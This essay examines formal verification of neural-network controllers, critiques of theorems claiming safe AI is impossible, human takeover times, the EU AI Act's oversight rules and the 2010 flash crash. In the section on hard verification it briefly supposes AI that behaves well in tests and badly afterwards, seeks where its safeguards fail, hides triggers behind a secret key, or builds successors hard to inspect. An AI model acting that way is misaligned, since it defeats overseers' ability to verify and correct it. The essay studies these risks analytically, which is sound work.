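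The computed sets can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose a controller removes half of a car's offset from the lane centre at each step, so that an offset x becomes x − 0.5x. An offset between −1 and 1 metre shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that treats the correction as independent of the offset will subtract a number between −0.5 and 0.5 from a number between −1 and 1, and get a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range will extend to 58 metres on either side of the lane centre, when the largest possible offset is about a millimetre.

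*Closing the Loop* (2026) reduces this error by carrying linear bounds from step to step, so that the program keeps track of how later states depend on the first one. However, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that highly precise methods scale poorly.

The problems that researchers use to compare closed-loop verification tools are still small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 of them. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a simulated drone, with a controller of three 64-unit layers, reaches its target height within five seconds. CORA failed on a 40-second spacecraft docking task, where simulated flights looked stable but the set of possible states it computed grew too large for a proof. In a cruise-control problem, CORA proved that, for starting speeds that vary by less than 1 per cent, a car keeps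 a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes, whereas real cars drive for hours.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. For two controllers that steer a robot around the same obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

A barrier certificate can extend a proof to unlimited time. It is a function h that is zero or positive for every safe state and negative for every unsafe one. Engineers must show that, from any safe state and under any allowed disturbance,

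h(next state) ≥ γ h(present state)

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can then never become negative, so the system never leaves the safe set.

For the car, let the safe set be offsets of up to 1 metre and let h(x) = 1 − x². Suppose wind can push the car up to 0.4 metres at each step. After the controller halves the offset, the car is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres from the centre, so h is at least 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is never more than 0.1. The condition therefore holds, and the car stays within a metre of the centre forever, provided the wind never pushes it more than 0.4 metres in a step.

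Finding a suitable h for a real machine is hard, so researchers sometimes train a second network to serve as h and then verify it. The 2026 competition included 12 such candidates, for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six valid and finding flaws in the other six.

### Certificates from samples

These proofs all need equations for how the machine moves, but the method in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) needs only observations. It takes many pairs of states, each pair observed one step apart, and searches for a function that meets the barrier condition on those pairs. If it finds one, the paper's theorem gives a guarantee with three allowances for error, δ, α₁ and α₂. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states have a probability of at least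 1 − α₂ of leading to another safe state.

One version of the method needs roughly this many observed pairs:

N = (2 / α₁α₂) (ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of adjustable parameters in the barrier function. With 20 parameters and all three allowances set at 1 per cent, N is about 490,000.

That guarantee is weak for a fast controller. The DIII-D network acts 4,000 times a second, so with a 1 per cent chance of leaving the safe set at each step, it would leave after 25 milliseconds on average. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per step, for which the formula would require more than 10¹⁷ observations. The guarantee covers 99 per cent of the safe states by volume, but a controller might spend most of its time in the other 1 per cent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't guarantee every trajectory, which they consider infeasible for such a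 black-box system. They intend engineers to reapply the guarantee at each step to monitor risk.

### What engineers can and cannot specify

A verifier needs a property to prove. The rule "never advise a climb when the intruder is above" is easy to write down for a network that takes the intruder's relative height as input and scores each possible advisory. The property is that whenever the height is positive, some other advisory scores better than a climb.

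A property can be stated exactly and still be wrong, as one of the ACAS Xu properties was. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

"Recognise every pedestrian" can't be written down in this form, so researchers usually prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one image, x₀, and show that the network N gives the same answer for every image close to it:

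|x − x₀| ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

Goodloe thinks this property gets so much attention partly because it is one of the few anyone knows how to state. The property has little to do with finding pedestrians. A proof for one photograph doesn't cover the same person a step further to the left. If the network misclassifies the photograph, the proof shows only that it misclassifies the neighbouring images too.

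Another approach is to replace the camera with a model of it. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and draws a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance throughout a range of distances and surroundings. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The properties are about distance, which is what matters on the road, but the proofs hold only for pictures the generator can draw.

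### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using models of this kind to assure the safety of AI in general. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

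Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the idea. The original plan was to create a common mathematical language for world models and specifications, use advanced AI to help write the models and find the proofs, and test the results in areas such as energy networks. An AI system would act only through a "gatekeeper" that had verified its behaviour.

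In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the threats that matter most. He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Nobody has the equations for harms that involve biology or human behaviour, or could measure the starting conditions in enough detail to use them.

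*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that cars and drones turn their sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, so that engineers can verify the planning that follows. But sensor noise and perception errors carry over into that description, and in an open world the link between observations and concepts such as "pedestrian" is often incomplete. The paper therefore advises against treating the description as "unquestionable ground truth" and recommends that perception components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail.

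Dickson's objection is strongest for general-purpose AI and weaker for fast controllers that deal mainly with well-understood physics. Even a crude model can reveal danger. Bak and Tran found collisions under ideal conditions, which left little reason to hope that noisy sensors and slower responses would make the networks safe. A proof of safety under the same conditions would have been much less informative.

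### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs in a formal language. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, trusted program checks each line and rejects any step that doesn't follow. AI can also build the verifiers. Stanley Bak, who co-wrote the ACAS Xu study, and Doug Webbe made a tool called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It came second in the main part of the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and Ladner and colleagues record no wrong answers from it.

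This removes much of the labour that made formal verification a job for specialists. It should also allow more realistic models, since engineers often assume perfect sensors or a steady intruder to keep the mathematics manageable. AI can also suggest specifications and world models, although Zheng and colleagues insist that people check these against the requirements and the system's observed behaviour.

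A proof checker can't compare a model with the world. If the model assumes that intruder aircraft fly straight, the checker will accept a valid proof based on it, however often real ones turn. Once engineers have proved a controller safe within its model, and trust the verifier and the computer that runs the network, the remaining risk is that the world departs from the model. To claim fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, they need grounds for believing that dangerous departures are at least that rare. Well-tested physics can provide those grounds for the motion of an aircraft, but evidence about the behaviour of pedestrians would have to come mostly from observation, which would take as many hours as testing the controller directly.

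## Theorems said to rule out safe AI

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out safe AI, or any way of showing that an AI is safe. Yao makes the broadest argument. Others build on results about the limits of computation that date back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

### The enumeration paradox

Yao's central argument has four premises:

- People use machine learning because they can't list the rules for the behaviour they want. If they could, they would write an ordinary program.
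- A safe system must obey every safety rule, including those that nobody can list.
- A learning system acquires a rule only from examples that cover it comprehensively.
- Nobody can assemble comprehensive examples of a rule without already knowing the whole rule.

Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

The first premise is false for some controllers. The engineers who trained networks for ACAS Xu already had a table of the advice they wanted the networks to give, so they could produce as many training examples as they liked. The premise is much more plausible for a car's perception system.

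The second premise treats all the rules for doing a task well as if they were safety rules. Nobody can list everything a good driver does, but the rule that a car must stay further from any obstacle than its braking distance can be written in one line. A car that obeyed this rule might drive badly in other ways, but it would not run into a stopped lorry.

The last premise is the most doubtful. People can label examples of a rule they can't state, as they do when they mark pedestrians in photographs. Their examples won't cover every case, and a network trained on them will make mistakes. Perfect safety is therefore impossible, but regulators only require a failure rate below a set maximum, and the paradox gives no reason to expect one failure rate rather than another.

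### Whether safe networks are too rare to find

Yao's first theorem is that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero. Measure is a general term for length, area or volume. A line drawn in a square has zero area, so a point chosen at random in the square has zero probability of landing on it. Yao infers that training will almost never reach a safe network, and that random sampling would need about 2^1,000,000 tries for a network with a million weights.

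The proof, in an appendix, defines a network's safety margin as the distance between its inputs and the boundary where its decisions become unsafe, and counts the network as safe if this margin is at least ε. Yao argues that a small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. This is true if the margin is exactly ε. But if the margin is 2ε, sufficiently small changes leave it above ε, because Yao also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the weights. Networks with nearly the same weights are then also safe, so the safe set has a positive volume and the theorem fails.

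The lane-keeping car from the discussion of barrier certificates shows this on a small scale. Suppose a network of two ReLUs removes a fraction p of the car's offset at each step when the car is right of centre, and a fraction q when it is left. Wind can push the car up to 0.4 metres per step. The car will always stay within a metre of the centre if p and q are both between 0.4 and 1.6. These safe settings form a square, and a random choice of p and q between 0 and 2 would fall inside it 36 per cent of the time.

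Yao's own experiment also contradicts the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. Yao presents this as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare, but if they had measure zero, the expected number would be zero. A random search would find one after about 270 tries on average. The 1 per cent threshold is lenient, however, and policies that meet an aviation safety target could be far rarer.

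The claim is more plausible if safety means an error rate of exactly zero. Yao tries to extend it to small positive error rates with a further theorem, but the proof gets a subset relation backwards. For example, it treats the policies with an error of at most 1 per cent as a subset of those with an error of at most 0.1 per cent, when the larger tolerance admits more policies.

Even a set that really has measure zero can be easy to reach. The settings of the lane-keeping network with p = q lie on a line, which has no area, but an engineer can reach it by using one number for both weights. Training can also head for a set of measure zero, because it isn't a random search. If the training error is shaped like a bowl, training moves toward the single point at the bottom. In another of Yao's theorems, training paths almost never meet the safe set, but the theorem takes as axioms that the safe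 set is thin and that training paths avoid thin sets.

### Hard verification and the 10⁻⁹ target

Yao also argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete. This means that one counterexample is enough to show that a policy is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm the safety of every safe policy. The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. Verifying that this policy is always safe is the same as verifying that the formula is always true, which is a well-known hard problem. This part of the argument is sound, and it agrees with the NP-completeness result that Katz and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

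Yao's proof has a problem when it allows for some error. A policy built this way might be unsafe on only one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof works only if the permitted error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. For a permitted rate of 10⁻⁹, m can be at most 29. A computer testing a million inputs a second would check all 537 million in nine minutes. Yao writes that 10⁻⁹ "falls squarely within this intractable region" for sufficiently complex systems. But adding variables makes 2⁻ᵐ smaller, which puts 10⁻⁹ further outside the region that the proof covers. Exact verification of larger systems at that error rate may still be hard, but this proof doesn't show it.

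A problem that is hard in the worst case can also be easy in practice, as shown by the tools that settled every ACAS Xu question within two minutes. Yao anticipates this objection and replies that advanced AI is different because it may search for the rare situations where its safeguards fail, or behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and because a single failure could be irreversible. These are good reasons to check every input instead of relying on average behaviour, but a formal verifier already does that. The worst case in complexity theory is the hardest network that anyone could submit to the verifier, and developers can choose networks that are easy to check. Yao's reply would be stronger if an AI designed its own successor and had a motive to make it hard to inspect, but a controller with fixed weights can't do this.

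Yao argues that some policies will always resist verification. The example is a policy that uses a secret key to decide when to act catastrophically, and Yao argues that finding a dangerous input would take exponential effort. But about half of all inputs to this policy are dangerous, so 20 random tests would fail to find one only about once in a million attempts. Srivastava's theorem on deliberate tampering shows that a policy with rare triggers would be much harder to expose.

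Yao needs the 10⁻⁹ requirement to make these results matter in practice, but mostly assumes it in the section presented as its derivation. Yao asserts that society will demand such reliability, then calculates that an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once per billion decisions would fail every 11.6 days. That calculation shows only that 10⁻⁹ per decision would be too lenient for aircraft, where the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per decision for this AI.

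Less critical functions have much looser limits. Yao argues more generally that the tolerable error must approach zero as an AI's capability, and therefore the damage it could do, grows without bound. The capability of a controller trained for one machine doesn't grow in this way.

The argument from disaster data starts from the correct calculation that a developer needs about a million random situations to expect to see a one-in-a-million disaster once. But developers don't have to wait for disasters they can foresee. They can push a dummy in front of a car on a test track, simulate an engine failure, or work out braking distances from physics.

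Yao only briefly sketches arguments for two other claims: that networks can't store all the safety rules they need, and that training for capability works against safety. The rules in the first claim include laws and cultural taboos, which a plasma controller doesn't need.

### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

Yao's complexity results concern checks that may take too long. For some questions about programs, no method works however long it runs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a small example in which opening a safe stands for any forbidden action. A program tests each even number from 4 upward in turn, and opens the safe if it ever finds one that isn't the sum of two primes.

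This program is fully transparent, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as open, with no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A proof would allow an assessor to approve this program, but no single method can assess every program of this kind. Suppose a program runs some other program, M, and opens the safe when M finishes. This is safe exactly when M never finishes, so a perfect safety checker could determine whether any program will finish. Turing proved that no such checker exists. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which would make any prediction wrong.

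Henry Rice generalised this result in 1953. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Many useful questions about programs can still be answered. For example, as the Alignment Forum's article *Rice's theorem* points out, running a program for five steps shows whether it finishes within five steps.

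In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. Their argument depends on the premise that such an AI could run any program, so checking it would mean checking every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, suggests that a similar argument would extend to all programs. Yet engineers routinely verify particular programs. In a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an advocate of provably safe AI likewise argues that nobody needs to verify software in general if designers build their own systems to be verifiable.

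Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, develop this reply by arguing that developers can start with components that provably have the property they want and combine them only in ways that preserve it. An ordinary feedforward network, in which data pass once from input to output, does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. An L-bit input has only 2ᴸ possible values, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle. An ACAS Xu network with five 32-bit inputs would require checking more than 10⁴⁸ cases, so verifiers check whole ranges of inputs instead. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, similarly describes full certification as NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program.

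A controller runs its network in a loop, however, and Melo and colleagues warn that the whole system can run forever even if the network itself always halts. They suggest forcing the system to stop with a counter or a final state that it cannot leave. This suits a software agent better than an aircraft in flight. For physical systems, a barrier certificate can show that the system stays within a set of safe states, without requiring it to stop.

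Unpredictable AI can also be kept within firm limits. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Turing and Gödel to argue that sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But if the software caps every steering command at ten degrees, no command will exceed that, whatever the network computes. Melo and colleagues propose a general version, in which a judge function replaces any unacceptable output with a default. They acknowledge that defining the judge function is the main difficulty.

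Some impossibility results limit what a safe AI can do but don't rule out safe AI. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. It proves that if a system is safe in this sense and people assume it is safe, it must fail at some tasks that humans can easily solve. This would matter for an AI meant to match people at every task, but a plasma controller only has to perform one.

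### Why a rulebook must reject some safe programs

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper follows a rulebook that requires evidence for every approval, which a machine must be able to check in finite time. No such rulebook can approve every program that never opens the safe without also approving one that does. However, a gatekeeper can eventually catch every unsafe program by running it until it opens the safe. If the requirement is instead that a program eventually answer every request, no rulebook can confirm all the programs that comply, or all those that don't.

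For any reliable rulebook, there is a safe program that the rulebook cannot approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Approving the program would therefore be a mistake, so a reliable rulebook never does. The search then goes on forever and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, such programs were only about 940 characters longer than the checkers that could not approve them.

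With a time limit, a gatekeeper can answer every question about a program's behavior by running the program until the limit. No faster method is always right, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts before time runs out. The same reasoning applies to finite computers. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, and for some programs a checker that is always right needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 2ᵐ.

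These tricks require a program that can run its own checker. The DIII-D plasma network does a small, fixed amount of arithmetic per decision, too little to run a verifier. Programs that defeat their checkers also seem rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running them for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but 128 steps missed none. Random programs are a poor guide to trained networks, and Pérez-Acle warns that other populations would give different rates.

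A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must approve and no forbidden ones. The list can leave out other safe programs. Linux already uses this approach for small programs, called eBPF programs, that extend the core of the operating system. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

A crude list can reject many safe systems. The simplest possible rule rejects any system that contains the forbidden action anywhere. Pérez-Acle tested this rule on every model of a certain small type. It approved 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. More careful rules would approve more of the safe models.

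### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the approach of Melo and colleagues fails once an AI can rewrite itself. An algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, though the check may take impractically long. But a self-modifying AI might become any possible finite system, and no algorithm can certify a safety property across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita also presents a theorem that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a system will still satisfy a safety property after its next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem by treating "keeps its safety status after the change" as a property of what the program computes.

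Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't remove the problem. A weaker supervisor could miss a violation, and one strong enough to understand the first AI would be just as hard to certify.

Gumbau Mezquita's exemption for systems that have stopped changing can cover most controllers, because their developers decide when to change them and can keep the old version in service until a verifier has approved the new one. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem need not apply if a system may make only a small, fixed set of changes, although this limits how much it can improve. A controller that keeps learning in flight and acts on what it learns before anyone has checked it would have no such protection.

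Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems states that an evolving system can fool any verifier that examines a finite part of its behaviour and accepts the system if that part is correct. A tool that reads a network's weights and proves a property for a whole range of inputs doesn't work this way. Gumbau Mezquita also counts a verifier's rejection of a safe system as a failure of trust. For a safety regulator, that mistake is very different from approving an unsafe system, because it loses a usable product, whereas a wrong approval may kill people.

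### What survives the replies

No general procedure can approve every safe system and reject every unsafe one. Developers therefore have to choose designs that their tools can check, and may have to give up better ones. This sacrifice is small for ACAS Xu and much larger for image recognition. It also grows as controllers gain abilities such as learning while in use or writing their own code, because the replies to these theorems depend on the system being fixed and bounded.

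Yao is right that nobody can list everything that might go wrong on a public road. Engineers can reduce this problem by specifying outcomes instead of causes. A rule about the distance to any obstacle also covers a ladder that has fallen off a van, even if nobody thought of ladders. But the rule works only if the car detects the ladder, and a perception network trained without such examples may miss it.

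## Speed, human oversight and tightly coupled systems

When tests and proofs leave doubts about a controller, a person might still catch its mistakes while it runs. Whether this is possible depends less on how often the controller makes decisions than on the time to harm. If a network adjusts the heater of a large water tank 4,000 times a second, its operator may still have an hour to notice a mistake, because the water warms slowly. A person can act as a backstop only if

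time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI companies and their regulators. It counts human control as meaningful only if people can step in "while intervention can still change the outcome."

### How quickly people take over

The best measurements come from automated driving. In some systems the driver can read or watch a film until the car asks for help. The driver then has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose a response, get hands and feet into position, and steer or brake.

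Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In the most urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds. Holding a phone or similar device added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, but this improvement may not carry over to the road, where months might pass between takeovers.

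These figures probably overstate how well drivers take over. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that participants knew they were in an experiment, that averages don't show how slow the slowest people were, and that the analysis measured how soon drivers responded but not how well. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

A safety argument has to cover slow drivers too. Suppose drivers' times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of reaction times, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of one second. One driver in a hundred would need more than 5.8 seconds, and one in 10,000 more than 9.6. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would have to recognise a stopped lorry from over 300 metres away to give all but the slowest one in 10,000 drivers enough time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues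 discuss also concluded that ten seconds seems adequate. But there is no agreed figure, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) still treat the design of sufficient time budgets as a subject for research.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Most takeover experiments give the driver a warning. Without one, the driver has to notice the problem first, and people are bad at this when problems are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

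Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, called such problems ironies because automation made them worse. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate. Operators' skills fade without practice, yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

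Bainbridge also argued that if a computer decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. With a neural network, the operator cannot reconstruct the reasoning afterwards either.

More time does not guarantee good supervision, because people tend to rely too much on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a mostly reliable automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people with no aid did. Some also followed its wrong advice when it was contradicted by other instruments they knew to be reliable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that safety-critical AI should always have a human in the loop, but accepts that this stops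 being a safeguard if the person treats the machine's suggestion as beyond challenge.

The table compares the time available in several tasks with what a person could do in that time.

| Situation | Time available | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Instability in a tokamak plasma | Milliseconds | In name only |
| Car at 100 km/h, stopped lorry comes into view at 70 metres | Half a second | In name only |
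| Fastest failures in a pressurised-water reactor | A few seconds | In name only |
| Missile 1.5 km from a warship, at 300 metres a second | Under 5 seconds | In name only, unless the crew is already alert |
| Two aircraft 60,000 feet apart, closing at 2,000 feet a second | Under 30 seconds | Possible for an alert pilot with a clear warning |
| Car approaching the end of its permitted road, with a countdown | 60 seconds | Possible for nearly all drivers who are awake |
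| Slow fault in a chemical plant | Several minutes or more | Possible, if an alarm draws attention to it |

Drivers who must watch the road while the car steers itself are a borderline case. They may have several seconds to deal with a hazard, but after the car has driven faultlessly for an hour, many will not be looking for hazards.

People can still supervise a fast controller on a slower timescale. California's regulators could not have braked a Waymo car as it entered a construction site, but they could bar the whole fleet from freeways. This kind of supervision helps with faults that show up first in minor incidents, but it cannot protect the first victim of a fault that gives no warning.

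### The argument from speed

Some critics of fast AI control argue that engineers have never fully trusted complicated machines, and that safety has relied on people to correct them. They conclude that nobody should use an untrusted controller that can cause harm within a second, because people could not correct it in time.

The second step is sound for tasks that people supervise only in name, but the first is wrong as a general history of safety. Airbags, automatic emergency braking and reactor shutdown systems act without human approval because people would be too slow. People control these systems by deciding in advance when they should act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people can control AI effectively without approving every action, by using limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested procedures.

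Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. On this view, a controller can be too fast for an operator to supervise and still be acceptable, provided its safety does not depend on the operator.

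The reply holds only if people can express the limit as something a machine can measure. An airbag needs to detect a sudden deceleration, and a reactor's shutdown system responds to quantities such as pressure and temperature. Emergency braking is harder because the car has to recognise an obstacle, and the braking system often relies on learned perception to do so. The safety device must also be more trustworthy than the controller it overrides, and it must finish acting before harm occurs.

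A machine that enforces limits also needs a safe state to put the system in. Dropping a reactor's control rods is expensive if the alarm was false, but it rarely endangers anyone. Full braking on a busy motorway can cause the kind of crash it was meant to prevent. These machines can replace human speed but not human improvisation, because whoever sets the limit has to foresee the danger, at least in outline. An operator with enough time can sometimes deal with a situation that nobody imagined, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends human variability as an indispensable asset for this kind of reason.

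### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret and override the system's output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

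Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, it does not require a person to approve each action and sets no response time, so a plasma controller could have a stop button that nobody could press in time. But the oversight must be effective and match the risk, so a regulator could reasonably reject such a button as the only protection. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* includes, also mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override, which come closer to what a fast controller needs.

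The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because awareness of a bias may not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law, by focusing on the companies that provide AI, neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. In a chapter summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses effective oversight in terms of the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer.

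Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already on the market are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

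Even then, the article does not cover many of the controllers in this dispute. Cars, aircraft and trains belong to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, officials who write detailed aviation rules for AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account. The July amendment moved machinery into Section B as well, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

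### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophes however well their operators and components perform. He was trying to explain accidents like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow placed nuclear plants and aircraft among the systems that are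 both complex and tightly coupled, where he expected small failures to combine occasionally into accidents. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

He also thought that no organisation could manage both properties well, because people on the spot must be free to improvise when interactions are unexpected, but must follow strict procedures and obey immediately when a system is tightly coupled. He weighed the potential for catastrophe against the cost of alternatives and concluded that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some other technologies, and tolerate and improve the rest, including flying.

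Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to defy this prediction, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that managers put safety first, people as well as equipment had backups, training was constant, and staff routinely learned from small errors. A carrier's crew normally follows a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing if they see something wrong. Advocates of this high-reliability school think good organisation can make hazardous technology very safe.

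Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He expected this record to favour the high-reliability school, since no accidental war had happened. But he found a series of near misses, and organisations that often hid their mistakes instead of learning from them. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near an early-warning radar in Greenland. It was flying there partly to check whether the radar was still intact if contact with it was lost. If the bomber had hit the radar, this backup might itself have produced a false signal of an attack.

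Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory, though the case he studied was unusually secretive. Airlines learn from published investigations of accidents and minor incidents, and they have become far safer since 1984 despite flying complex, tightly coupled machines. Perrow's theory also gives no failure rate. Any system with some chance of a catastrophe will have one eventually, but a regulator needs to know whether to expect it in ten years or a million. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends an engineering approach called systems safety for AI. Engineers who take this approach accept that accidents arise from combinations of causes, but believe they can design out or control the hazards.

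Fast controllers are tightly coupled almost by definition. Opacity adds to complexity in Perrow's sense only if the controller is connected to many other things. The plasma network in DIII-D is hard to understand, but it does one job on one machine. Thousands of learned controllers that respond to one another would be much closer to what Perrow meant. Financial markets have used programs that respond to one another for years, though mostly ones whose rules their owners could read.

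### The flash crash

At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when investors in American markets were already nervous, an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The fund's program sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

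By 2.45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that 27,000 contracts changed hands in about 15 seconds. The E-mini's price had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and traders who exploit gaps between futures and share prices had spread the fall to the stock market. At 2.45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2.51.

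This fits Perrow's theory well. The selling program did what its owner set it to do, and the harm came from how other programs responded. Some of those programs were safeguards that many trading firms used to stop trading when prices moved too far. As firms withdrew, some shares briefly sold for a cent. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which presents findings by staff of the two American market regulators, explains that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but a market can run out of buyers if many withdraw at once.

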